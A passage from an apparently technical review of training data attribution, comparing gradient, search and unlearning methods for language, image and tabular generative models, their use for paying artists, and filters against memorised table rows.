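In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested BM25 on whole generated sentences. Their own method, DABGO, makes two copies of the trained model, then takes ten gradient steps to make the generated text more likely in one copy and ten to make it less likely in the other. It then ranks the training records by how much their loss differs between the copies. The assumption is that if training on the generated text strongly affects a record's loss, training on that record strongly affected the generated text. The influence function formula supports this, because swapping the record and the generated text doesn't change its result.

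They trained small models from scratch, one on Wikipedia abstracts and another on books from Project Gutenberg. In their version of the tail-patch test, they trained for one step on a method's top records together and measured the absolute percentage change in the probability of the generated text.

| Method | Wikipedia, top record | Wikipedia, top 20 | Gutenberg, top record | Gutenberg, top 20 |
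|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random records | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

BM25 had the largest effect with a single Wikipedia record, while TrackStar barely beat random choice. This reverses Chang and colleagues' result. However, Berdoz and colleagues used far smaller models and left out TrackStar's adjustment for the type of query, so the comparison does not show which method is better in general. Their measure counts both falls and rises in probability, which suits DABGO because it ranks records by absolute change.

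They also ran a removal test, which is better evidence because it does not depend on an extra gradient step. They removed each method's top 20, 50 or 100 records from the Gutenberg data (0.1%, 0.3% and 0.6%) and retrained. The loss on the generated text was highest after removing DABGO's top records. But the test used only four generated samples, too few to establish a general ranking of the methods. The training records also overlapped by half, so most of the text in a removed record remained in its neighbours unless those were removed too.

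### Which of these is attribution?

Researchers disagree about what "attribution" should mean. Chang and colleagues use it for finding documents that state a fact, and use "influence" for the effect on the model. Berdoz and colleagues reserve "attribution" for causal influence and say that overlapping wording is not the goal.

Li and colleagues argue that auditors need a short list of documents they can read and check. They describe causal influence as a separate, complementary question, and caution that a high rank in their system does not prove a document caused an output. Gurioli and colleagues similarly distinguish finding a possible source for generated code from showing that the model memorised it.

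The case for search is strongest when a text has many copies. In the ten-record example, search would find all five copies of phrase B, although each has little influence on its own. A publisher checking whether its articles are in the training data would want to find all five. High influence scores can also be hard to interpret. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that a record may score highly because of another feature that tends to occur alongside the one of interest. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that matching leave-one-out measurements does not guarantee better retrieval, because those measurements are noisy.

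But similarity is a poor guide to what removing a document would do to a model, as it was for generated images. Calling a search result an attribution is therefore misleading when a developer is deciding which data to remove, or when someone wants to pay authors according to their effect on the model.

Search methods and gradient methods can't easily replace each other. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models. They tested how well one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same type, such as two gradient methods. Across types, only word-overlap and embedding methods predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy. Using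 BM25 to choose candidates for a gradient method may therefore discard many of the documents that the gradient method would rank highest.

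## Attributing generated images with gradients and unlearning

Generated images can also be attributed by searching for similar training images or by estimating influence from gradients, but gradients are harder to use here than with language models. A change in a language model's total loss on a text directly measures how much more likely the model has become to write it. A diffusion model's denoising loss gives only a lower bound on an image's log-probability, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), and only when the noise levels are weighted in a particular way. Developers usually train without this weighting because the images come out better.

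Two diffusion models can also have the same loss and still generate different pictures. Suppose the true noise in a pixel is 0, and one model estimates it at 0.3 and the other at −0.3. Both have a squared error of 0.09, but they would push the pixel in opposite directions. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, measured how much this matters. They generated 60 small photographs, then generated them again from the same noise after retraining the model without 1,000 random training images. The pixel distance between the old and new pictures had a correlation of 0.257 with the change in loss and 0.485 with the difference between the two models' noise estimates.

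Gradients also vary with the noise level and with the random noise added to the image. If the gradients are much larger at some noise levels, those levels dominate the average. Averaging over more levels helps, but each one takes another backward pass for every training image. TRAK, Park and colleagues' gradient method, had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.022 with 10 noise levels and 0.103 with 100 on images generated by a model trained on CIFAR-10.

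### Better scores from an unjustified loss

The obvious way to adapt TRAK to diffusion models is to use gradients of the denoising loss. In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng and colleagues tried this and several alternatives on 5,000 photographs from two CIFAR-10 classes, a set they call CIFAR-2. These are three of their results with 1,000 noise levels:

| Quantity whose gradient the method uses | LDS on generated images |
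|---|---|
| Denoising loss with ELBO weights | 0.058 |
| Denoising loss used in training | 0.155 |
| Squared size of the network's noise estimate | 0.239 |

The best of these ignores the actual noise in the image, so it does not measure the network's error, while the worst has the closest theoretical connection to the image's probability.

The gradients differ only in their first factor. The gradient of the training loss is 2(ε̂ − ε)·∇ε̂ and the gradient of the squared estimate is 2ε̂·∇ε̂, where ε is the true noise, ε̂ is the network's estimate and ∇ε̂ is the sensitivity of that estimate to the parameters. Zheng and colleagues also tried replacing the first factor with mixtures of the form ηε̂ − (1 − η)ε. The LDS was lowest at η = 0.5, which corresponds to the training loss, and rose towards both ends of the range. Even multiplying the sensitivities by the random noise alone worked better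 than multiplying them by the error. They suggest that the alternatives preserve more information about the sensitivities, but they do not have a full explanation. They named the version with the squared estimate D-TRAK.

Lin and colleagues responded by deriving the Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS), which estimates the squared difference between the noise estimates of the original model and those of a model retrained without the training image. DAS approximates the retrained model with a single step based on gradients and curvature, much as an influence function does. They argue that D-TRAK works because it removes the true noise from the comparison, but that it loses information by reducing the noise estimates for a whole image to one number.

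| LDS on generated images, 100 noise levels | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-2 | ArtBench-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.087 | 0.066 |
| TRAK | 0.159 | 0.103 | 0.200 | 0.195 |
| D-TRAK | 0.257 | 0.161 | 0.265 | 0.239 |
| DAS | 0.307 | 0.237 | 0.323 | 0.328 |

CLIP is a network that gives matching images and captions similar embeddings. One ArtBench set contains paintings in two styles and the other in five. The LDS here measures changes in the denoising loss, which Lin and colleagues criticise. It is therefore odd that two methods that avoid the loss predict these changes better than the gradient of the loss does.

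A removal test on CIFAR-2 measured how much generated images changed after retraining without the 1,000 training images each method ranked highest. The median pixel distance from the original generated image was 5.90 for TRAK, 8.97 for D-TRAK and 10.58 for DAS. This agrees with the LDS results, although removing 1,000 images takes away a fifth of the training set.

### Making the model forget its own picture

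Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, define a set of training images as influential for a generated image if a model retrained without the set could no longer produce that image. Unlearning is a substitute for retraining that takes less computation. One could make a copy of the model forget a training image, measure how much the copy's loss on the generated image rises, and repeat this for every training image. But the photo collection MSCOCO has 118,287 training images, so attributing one generated image would take 118,287 unlearning runs.

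Wang and colleagues make the model forget the generated image, as if it had been part of the training data, and then measure how much the loss rises on each training image. They rank the training images by this rise, largest first. The method needs only one unlearning run per generated image, because the same altered model can be used to test every training image.

The influence function formula justifies the swap, as it did for DABGO's method for text. Let g_q and g_z be the gradients of the loss on the generated image and on a training image, N the number of training images, and F a matrix that stands in for the curvature. One unlearning step moves the parameters by (α/N)·F⁻¹g_q, where α sets the step size. To a first approximation, the loss on the training image then changes by

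(α/N) · g_zᵀ F⁻¹ g_q

Apart from the constant α, this is the influence function's estimate of how much removing the training image would raise the loss on the generated one.

In the meal-price example, one movement of the parameters is enough to score every receipt. The estimate for a full meal had the gradient (1, 1), and the inverse Hessian had entries 1.25 and 5, so with ten receipts the movement for that query is (0.125, 0.5). Multiplying it by the gradient of the $14 main course, (−4, 0), gives −0.50, and multiplying it by the gradient of the $7 dessert, (0, −2), gives −1.00, the same figures as before. Wang and colleagues measure the actual losses after the movement instead of multiplying gradients, so they also avoid storing a gradient for each training image.

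Simply raising the loss on the generated image would wreck the model, which would forget unrelated things as well. Wang and colleagues therefore minimise

−(loss on the generated image) + (N/2) · (θ − θ₀)ᵀ F (θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ stands for the original parameters and F is the Fisher information matrix, which approximates how much the loss on the training data rises when a parameter moves. The second term makes it costly to change parameters that the training images depend on. To keep F manageable, they use only its diagonal. They also restrict the changes to the layers that connect the words of the prompt to parts of the picture.

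### Retraining without the top-ranked photographs

To test the method, Wang and colleagues generated 110 images with a model trained on MSCOCO. For each image and each attribution method, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 highest-ranked photographs and trained a new model from scratch, which comes to 330 training runs per method. They measured how much the loss on the generated image increased in the new model. They also used the new model to regenerate the image from the same prompt and noise, and compared the result with the original using CLIP.

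| Method | Rise in loss, 500 removed (×10⁻³) | 1,000 removed (×10⁻³) | 4,000 removed (×10⁻³) | CLIP similarity, 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.79 |
| DINO similarity | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 0.63 |
| TRAK | 5.2 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 0.75 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 0.64 |
| Unlearning the generated image | 5.6 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 0.64 |

Removing photographs at random raised the loss by 3.5 units whether 500 or 4,000 were removed, so this increase probably comes from retraining itself. Removing the 500 photographs ranked highest by unlearning, 0.42% of the data, raised the loss by 2.1 units more than random removal did.

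The results for unlearning and D-TRAK are too close to separate, given standard errors of about 0.16 for 500 photographs and 0.3 for 4,000. D-TRAK also changed the pixels of the regenerated pictures more. DINO is an image-recognition network that uses no information about the generator, but with 4,000 photographs, the lookalikes it picked had more effect than the photographs TRAK picked. This is a reason not to dismiss similarity.

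Wang and colleagues found that without the Fisher term, the method did no better than random removal. With 4,000 photographs removed, loss rose by 8.4 units when the method changed all the model's weights, compared with 9.8 units when it changed the prompt layers.

The method can also attribute part of a picture. For a generated scene with a motorcycle and a stop sign, Wang and colleagues made the model forget only the pixels inside a box around one object at a time, and found different training images for each. But the method scores training images individually and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so it can miss a group of images that matter only in combination.

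### Learning to imitate the rankings

Unlearning needs only one short training run per generated image, but it then has to compute the loss on every training image at several noise levels. On MSCOCO this takes 2.28 hours per generated image on an Nvidia A100 processor, compared with 21.5 seconds to generate the image. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict the rankings of training images instead.

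They first improved the rankings by replacing the diagonal of F with EK-FAC, the curvature approximation that Grosse and colleagues applied to language models. Then they generated 5,000 images and ranked the 10,000 most similar photographs for each one. The small network starts from DINO's embedding of the image and CLIP's embedding of the caption, and learns to adjust them so that influential photographs end up close to the generated image and can be found with a nearest-neighbour search.

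| Method on MSCOCO | Time per image | Storage | Rise in loss, 500 removed (×10⁻³) | 4,000 removed (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with EK-FAC | 2.28 hours | 1.9 GB | 5.83 | 10.70 |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 seconds | 30 GB | 5.44 | 9.59 |
| Learned embeddings | 18.7 ms | 354 MB | 5.28 | 9.35 |
| Same embeddings before learning | 18.6 ms | 578 MB | 4.88 | 8.02 |

The learned embeddings close roughly half of the gap between plain similarity and unlearning. These times exclude the time needed to make the 5,000 rankings. If that time is proportional to the number of photographs ranked, it is nearly 1,000 processor-hours, which the embeddings would save over about 420 attributions.

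Wang and colleagues also trained embeddings for Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model trained on hundreds of millions of web images. Retraining it was too expensive, so they tested only whether the embeddings reproduced the unlearning rankings among 100,000 candidates per picture. This test doesn't show whether those rankings were correct. Text embeddings were necessary for good results, apparently because the unlearning scores for this model follow the similarity between captions and prompts.

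### Mirrored unlearning with matched noise

*Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) keeps the swapped roles but changes both halves of the procedure. Instead of using the Fisher term, it continues ordinary training on the training data while raising the loss on the generated image. It caps that loss at the level of an untrained network and stops once the loss reaches 95% of the cap, so an image that is harder to forget gets more steps.

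To score a training image, they use the same 100 combinations of noise level and random noise before and after unlearning. For each combination they calculate

(loss after − loss before) ÷ (loss after + loss before)

and then take the average. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores only 0.09. They call the whole method MUCS.

Their test removes the top 2% of training images for each of 20 generated pictures, all at once, and retrains the model. The result is an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a picture regenerated after these removals resembles its original less than one regenerated after random removals. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. These are averages over four measures of similarity and six repetitions:

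| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 |
| D-TRAK | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.713 |
| DAS | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| Wang and colleagues' unlearning | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 |
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |

MUCS was also 1.5 to 2.9 times faster than the other unlearning and gradient methods. Using the same noise before and after unlearning mattered most to its performance. Using different noise lowered the AUC on MSCOCO by 19%, whereas replacing the ratio with a subtraction lowered it by about 6%.

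Wang and colleagues' method came out near chance, which is surprising given its success in their own test. Serrà and colleagues blame its design and the difficulty of choosing its settings, which they tuned only on CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 model takes no prompt, so it lacks the prompt layers that worked best in the original test. The poor result may therefore reflect how well the method transfers to other models more than its accuracy in the setting its designers tuned it for. Poor transfer is still a serious weakness for anyone who can't check the method by retraining.

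### Distilled score differences

Liu, Serrà and colleagues returned to gradients in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026). The "score" is the direction in which a noisy picture would become more probable, and the network's output determines it. Their method, TID, estimates how much removing a training image would change the score around noisy versions of the generated picture. DAS estimates the same quantity for the simplest diffusion models, but TID also applies to newer types. TID uses a method related to EK-FAC for the curvature, scales the gradients to equal length, and uses the same noise for the generated picture and every training image.

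TID has to recompute gradients for the whole training set each time it runs, because storing them for CIFAR-10 alone would take about a petabyte. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small network, TIDE, to imitate its rankings using the diffusion model's own internal activity. They tested both with the procedure that Serrà and colleagues used, on newly trained models:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MSCOCO |
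|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

TIDE attributes an image in milliseconds, 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than TID. Preparing it took 3.8 to 10 hours on one H100 GPU, depending on the dataset, and its stored embeddings take up at most 0.36 GB. Its scores are not clearly different from those of MUCS on any of the three datasets, given standard errors of 0.01 to 0.03.

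The comparison with CLIP is a little unfair because CLIP removed only 21% of the ArtBench-10 training set, compared with 28.5% for TID. CLIP removed less because it tended to pick the same training images for many of the 20 pictures.

Liu and colleagues also tested their choices one at a time on CIFAR-10. Using the gradient of the denoising loss lowered the AUC by 9.3%, while D-TRAK's squared estimate lowered it by 2.5%. Since the curvature was the same in each case, this supports Lin and colleagues' argument that the loss is the wrong target. But restoring two correction terms from the derivation changed the AUC by at most 0.3%, so following the theory more closely does not always help.

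The AUC can be high even when the removals change the pictures only modestly. On CIFAR-10, removing the training images TIDE selected reduced the similarity between old and new pictures by 16% on average, compared with 2–3% for random removals.

### Removing a whole style

People often want to know how much an artist or a style influenced a generated image, rather than a single training image. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) returns to unlearning the training data, which is practical when there are only a few groups. For each group, it trains a copy of the full model to behave as if the group had been absent from the training data. The group's score is the ELBO of the generated image under the full model minus its ELBO under the copy. The same copies can be used for any number of generated images.

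Raising the loss on the group would not show what a model trained without that group would have learned. For models without prompts, Murata and colleagues add noise to an image from the group and train the copy to denoise it towards similar images in the other groups. For text-to-image models, they rewrite the prompt to keep its subject but use one of the remaining styles. They then train the copy to respond to the original prompt as the full model responds to the rewritten one. In both cases, a second loss term keeps the copy close to the full model on the remaining images.

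Two tests compared the results with models retrained without each group. The first used the ten CIFAR-10 classes and 2,048 generated images. The second used Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on 60 artistic styles, with 320 generated images and 16 of the styles as candidates.

| Method | Same top class as retraining | Total time, classes | Same top style as retraining | Total time, styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
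| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | Under 1 minute | 33.8% | Under 1 minute |
| DAS, summed over each group | 71.6% | 35 hours | | |
| Wang and colleagues' unlearning | | | 4.7% | 159 hours |
| GUDA | 72.7% | 2 hours | 45.6% | 9 hours |
| Retraining | | 208 hours | | 46 hours |

Murata and colleagues argue that adding up single-image scores fails for groups because the images interact. Their DAS result only weakly supports this, since its summed scores came within about one percentage point of GUDA on the classes. GUDA's clearer advantage there is speed. For styles, GUDA beats CLIP by 12 points, but its top style matches the one found by retraining less than half the time.

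GUDA agrees poorly with retraining further down the list. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.265 for the classes and 0.239 for the styles. Some of the disagreement may be retraining noise, as there was only one retrained model per group. The style test also covers only the fine-tuning data. Stable Diffusion had been trained on a great deal of art before fine-tuning, and neither GUDA nor retraining removed the effect of that earlier training.

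### Paying artists and musicians

Several of these papers mention payment as a use for attribution, and Serrà and colleagues suggest that it could help divide royalties from generated music. Choi, Koo and colleagues at Sony adapted Wang and colleagues' method to text-to-music models in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (2025). Their version scores individual recordings rather than a musician's whole catalogue. According to Serrà and colleagues, it also uses a fixed number of unlearning steps and different noise before and after them. Mismatched noise harmed the results most in the image tests, so it could well make the music scores less reliable too.

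Attribution used to cost too much for image services to pay artists for each generated image. Wang and colleagues (2025) note that these services typically charge 5 to 10 cents per picture. Even at $1 per processor-hour, 2.28 hours of unlearning would cost over 20 times that price. Learned embeddings solve this problem, but they only rank the training images. A ranking could support a fixed payment to the ten highest-ranked artists, but it doesn't show whether the first artist contributed twice as much as the second or a hundred times as much.

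DAS and TID produce numbers rather than ranks, but these are squared differences, which discard the direction of the change. An image that pushed the model away from the generated picture could score as highly as one that pulled it closer, and its owner would be paid the same. The scores of individual images also don't sum to the score for removing them together. If two training images each shift an estimate by 1 in the same direction, each scores 1, but removing both shifts the estimate by 2, for a score of 4. If they shift it in opposite directions, removing both has no effect and the joint score is 0.

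GUDA's scores can be positive or negative and apply to a whole catalogue at once, which makes them a better basis for dividing money among a small number of rights holders. Computing them for a large number would be slow. At the speed of the style test, 1,000 artists would need about 460 hours of unlearning, and attributing each picture would then take about 18 minutes, because the program has to evaluate it with every artist's copy of the model.

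Even when the effect of removing each training example is measured exactly, the separate effects may not add up to the effect of removing them all together. In the ten-record example, the separate influences of the five copies of phrase B add up to 0.278, but removing all five lowers the phrase's probability by 0.500. If five authors who each own one copy sell them to a single publisher, the total payment based on removal nearly doubles, although the data and the model are unchanged. Separate effects can also add up to more than the combined effect. If a generated picture depends on two training images that matter only together, the model can't produce it without both, so payments based on removing each image separately would cover the same picture twice.

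The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this mismatch. It considers every order in which the contributors could be added and gives each one the average gain from adding them. If the other five records are always present, each B author gets 0.1, and the five shares add up to exactly 0.500. Calculating it exactly would require a model for every combination of contributors. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) uses pruning and fine-tuning to evaluate the combinations with less computation. According to Murata and colleagues, it credits contributors for the model as a whole instead of for each picture. Shares that add up correctly can still be unfair, because anyone who adds a copy of someone else's work to the training data would get part of the original contributor's share.

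If a service paid only the top style for each picture, using GUDA instead of retraining would change which style was paid for 54% of the pictures in the style test. Random errors in the scores would partly cancel out over many pictures, so monthly totals would be more trustworthy than individual payments. Systematic errors would remain in those totals. If scores follow captions, as they seem to for Stable Diffusion, an artist whose captions resemble popular prompts would be overpaid every month, and other artists could rewrite their captions to match those prompts.

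The choice of method could matter as much as its accuracy. Serrà and colleagues found that almost no two methods shared more than 35% of their top-ranked training images, so switching methods could send most of the money to different people. If no single training image has much effect on a picture, as Dai and Gifford found for larger training sets, dividing a fixed sum in proportion to the scores would mostly reflect noise. Liu and colleagues warn that attribution scores alone do not establish that anyone is entitled to compensation.

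## Ranking table rows by how often they are copied, then removing them

The methods for images start from a generated picture and look for the training images behind it. Someone worried about leaks can instead generate many samples, count how often they reproduce each training record, remove the most-copied records and train again. Fang and colleagues did this with tables in the study used earlier as an example of a removal test. They also tried to predict from early training which rows a model would copy most.

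### Removing the most-copied census records

Their main model was TabDDPM, a diffusion model for rows that mix numbers and categories. They trained it on three public datasets: Adult (records from the 1994 US census), Default (credit card clients in Taiwan) and Shoppers (visits to online shops). Most training rows had few or no copies by the distance ratio test, but a small number had many.

Chance alone would produce some of this unevenness. Suppose a model generates as many rows as the training set has, 31.33% of them are copies, and every training row is equally likely to be copied. About 4% of the training rows would then be copied two or more times and 23% exactly once, so the most-copied 10% would account for 46% of all copies. But removing those rows would help no more than removing random ones, so the removal test is better evidence than the uneven counts that some rows are more prone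 to being copied.

| Share of Adult removed | Copying rate, random rows removed | Copying rate, most-copied rows removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.33% | 31.33% | |
| 5% | 31.82% | 26.12% | 5.70 |
| 10% | 26.35% | 19.35% | 7.00 |
| 20% | 27.63% | 19.86% | 7.77 |

Removing the most-copied rows reduced copying more than random removal every time, so at least some of the differences in how often rows are copied seem to be real. Removing 5% of rows at random barely changed the copying rate, but removing 10% lowered it by 5 points, which is odd because a smaller table should if anything lead to more copying. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had found more copying in *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data* when they trained on small fractions of the same datasets.

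These removal results have no error bars. In the study's other experiments on Adult, which averaged five runs, the standard deviation was between about 0.2 and 2 points. That is too small to easily explain a 5-point drop, so something besides the choice of rows may have differed between the runs. This makes the ranking's 7-point advantage less certain than it looks, although the three differences agree with each other.

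### Signals during training

To see whether the most-copied rows stand out early in training, Fang and colleagues generated new rows at intervals and recorded which training rows these copied. The 5% of training rows copied most often were first copied somewhat earlier than the rest.

A forgetting event occurs when the model copies a row at one check but not at the next. The top 5% of rows had many more of these events than the other rows, and had them earlier. The largest gap between the two groups' cumulative curves was 8.36 percentage points on Shoppers, 4.66 on Default and 1.28 on Adult. Measured along the time axis, the largest gaps were about 650, 140 and 40 epochs (passes through the training data), respectively. All three differences are statistically significant, but with thousands of rows even a tiny difference can be significant.

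"Forgetting" may be a misleading name, because the same pattern would appear in a model that had stopped changing. Suppose each check generates a new set of rows. A training row that is copied once per set on average would appear in 63% of the sets, and would go from copied to not copied between 23% of consecutive checks. For a row that is copied 0.05 times per set on average, that change would happen between only 5% of consecutive checks. This row would also take much longer to be copied for the first time, so a difference in when two rows are first copied doesn't show that the model learned one before the other.

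The signal that Fang and colleagues ended up using is Mem-AUC (memorisation area under the curve). For a given training row, take all the generated rows that are closer to it than to any other training row, and calculate the distance ratio r for each. Then

Mem-AUC = ∫₀¹ (share of these ratios below τ) dτ = 1 − (average ratio)

If three generated rows have ratios of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, the average is 0.4 and the Mem-AUC is 0.6. The measure avoids a fixed threshold, but it does not count copies. For example, a training row with one generated neighbour at a ratio of 0.1 scores 0.9, while a row with 100 generated neighbours, 40 of them copies, could easily score 0.5.

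The average Mem-AUC of the 10% most-copied rows rose to a sharp peak early in training, while the average for the other rows rose slowly and stayed low. Fang and colleagues then measured how well this early signal predicts which rows end up heavily copied. A heavily copied row had a higher predicted risk than one of the other rows 74% of the time on Default, 77% on Adult and 80% on Shoppers, where guessing would give 50%.

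So predicted risk helps identify the rows that the model copies most, but only weakly. If predicted risk is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a probability of 77% means that the riskiest tenth of the rows would contain only about a third of the most-copied tenth.

### DynamicCut

Fang and colleagues turned this signal into a filter called DynamicCut:

1. Train the model for an early window of T epochs, calculating every row's Mem-AUC once every 10 epochs.
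2. Score each row by the average of the highest 10% of its Mem-AUC values.
3. Remove the 10% of rows with the highest scores.
4. Train a new model on the remaining rows.

The monitoring adds three to seven minutes to about an hour of training, not counting the time needed to train the second model.

They tested the filter on TabDDPM and on two models that do not use diffusion. CTGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates rows and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. TVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress rows and reconstruct them. The table gives copying rates over five runs, with standard deviations.

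| Dataset | Model | All rows | After DynamicCut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | TabDDPM | 19.33 ± 0.45% | 18.69 ± 1.04% |
| Default | CTGAN | 12.83 ± 0.63% | 12.60 ± 0.20% |
| Default | TVAE | 17.22 ± 0.43% | 16.75 ± 0.60% |
| Shoppers | TabDDPM | 31.37 ± 0.31% | 29.41 ± 2.38% |
| Shoppers | CTGAN | 19.80 ± 1.15% | 19.64 ± 0.45% |
| Shoppers | TVAE | 23.17 ± 0.77% | 22.65 ± 0.83% |
| Adult | TabDDPM | 31.01 ± 0.18% | 26.80 ± 1.03% |
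| Adult | CTGAN | 21.68 ± 0.62% | 16.64 ± 0.27% |
| Adult | TVAE | 30.78 ± 0.41% | 25.93 ± 1.10% |

Copying fell in all nine comparisons, but only the drops on Adult, of 4 to 5 points, are clear. On Default and Shoppers, every drop is smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations. Six drops out of six would be unlikely if the filter did nothing, but the effect on these two datasets is slight.

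Even these had a drawback. With TabDDPM on Adult, the generated rows covered less of the real data's variety, with the coverage measure falling from 51.5% to 45.5%. Classifiers trained on the generated rows were about as good as before.

### The missing comparison

On Adult, DynamicCut lowered TabDDPM's copying rate to 26.80%. Removing the same share of rows at random lowered it to 26.35%, and removing the rows with the highest final copy counts lowered it to 19.35%. On these figures, the early ranking did no better than random removal. This comparison is rough because the random result has no error bar, but it is the only one available, since the study never compares DynamicCut with random removal under the same conditions, in its main experiments or its appendices.

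A predictor that finds about a third of the most-copied rows should still have beaten random removal slightly. The scoring rule may partly explain why it did not. Judging by the reported monitoring times, the window on Adult seems to have been about 500 epochs, which gives 50 Mem-AUC values per row. If a training row is nearest to just one generated row at each check, and its ratio is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, its five highest values would average about 0.94. A row with 20 generated neighbours at every check and a steady average ratio of 0.3 would score only a little over 0.7, although the model copies it constantly. Averaging the highest values therefore favours rows whose scores fluctuate because few generated rows are near them.

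Other experiments in the appendices combined the filter with TabCutMix, a method from the 2024 paper that creates extra training rows by swapping some values between two rows of the same class. Comparing the combination with TabCutMix alone shows what the filter added and how much this depended on the length of the early window.

| TabDDPM trained with | Copying rate, Default | Copying rate, Shoppers |
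|---|---|---|
| Original rows only | 19.33% | 31.37% |
| TabCutMix alone | 16.76% | 25.56% |
| TabCutMix and filter, standard window (600 or 2,000 epochs) | 15.79% | 24.24% |
| TabCutMix and filter, window 100 epochs longer | 18.14% | 28.11% |
| TabCutMix and filter, window 200 epochs longer | 19.10% | 29.69% |

With the standard window, adding the filter to TabCutMix improved results by about 1 point, with standard deviations above 2 points. With a slightly longer window, the combination did worse than TabCutMix alone. Fang and colleagues suggest that a long window dilutes the early signal. That is hard to believe for Shoppers, because the window grew by only 5%, from 2,000 epochs to 2,100, and the score uses only each row's highest values. More likely, the standard settings happened to do well on these datasets and the differences are mostly noise.

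It is also not clear that 2,000 epochs is early. In the 2024 paper, TabDDPM's copying rate was still fluctuating over runs of up to 4,000 epochs. If the later models trained for that long, the window on Shoppers covers half of the training.

### Using one model's ranking on another

If the same rows were at risk in every model, a developer could rank them once and reuse the list. Fang and colleagues tested this by removing the rows that TabDDPM's early signals had picked out and then training CTGAN and TVAE on the rest. They report that the rankings transfer well, because copying fell compared with the original models. But these models also used TabCutMix, which accounts for most of the improvement:

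| Model and dataset | TabCutMix alone | With filter, model's own ranking | With filter, TabDDPM's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN, Default | 12.87% | 12.47% | 12.69% |
| CTGAN, Shoppers | 19.06% | 18.71% | 18.58% |
| CTGAN, Adult | 19.80% | 16.53% | 19.71% |
| TVAE, Default | 16.42% | 16.32% | 16.54% |
| TVAE, Shoppers | 20.81% | 20.30% | 19.54% |
| TVAE, Adult | 29.39% | 26.11% | 28.68% |

TabDDPM's ranking lowered CTGAN's copying rate on Adult by only 0.09 points more than TabCutMix did alone. In the other five cases, the change ranged from a rise of 0.12 points to a fall of 1.27, which is too little to show that the rankings transfer.

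The same table contains the best evidence for DynamicCut. The runs in the last two columns remove the same number of rows and differ only in the ranking, so TabDDPM's ranking is an accidental control. On Adult, the model's own ranking did better than TabDDPM's by 3.2 points for CTGAN and 2.6 points for TVAE, with standard deviations below 0.9. Early signals therefore seem to identify rows that matter to that particular model, at least on this dataset. On Default and Shoppers, the choice of ranking made no clear difference.

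### Copies that may be coincidences

All these numbers depend on the distance ratio test, which may be unreliable on tables. The 2024 paper's formula for the distance between two rows counts the categorical columns in which they differ, then adds the straight-line distance over the numerical columns, with that total numerical distance rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. As written, the formula does not first put the numerical columns on a common scale. In Adult, one column is a survey weight with values around 100,000, while ages and weekly hours are below 100, so the weight would almost entirely determine the numerical distance.

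An example that Fang and colleagues present as memorised is consistent with this. The real record describes a divorced saleswoman aged 42 who works 42 hours a week, and has a survey weight of 108,502. The generated row has the same value in every categorical column and a weight of about 107,842, but its age is 55 and its working week is 68 hours.

If a single numeric column dominates the distance, even a model that copied nothing would often fail the test. Suppose the second-nearest training row is at distance 9 from a generated row. The nearest one could be anywhere within 9 on either side, so it has about a one in three chance of being within 3, which counts as a copy. The chance would fall to one in nine if two columns mattered equally, and to one in 27 with three. Adult's categorical columns complicate the calculation, but its copying rate of 31% is close to the one third that chance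 alone would produce with one dominant column. The 2024 paper found that rates at thresholds of one half, one third and one quarter are highly correlated, but this does not rule out the problem, because the wrong distance would distort all three.

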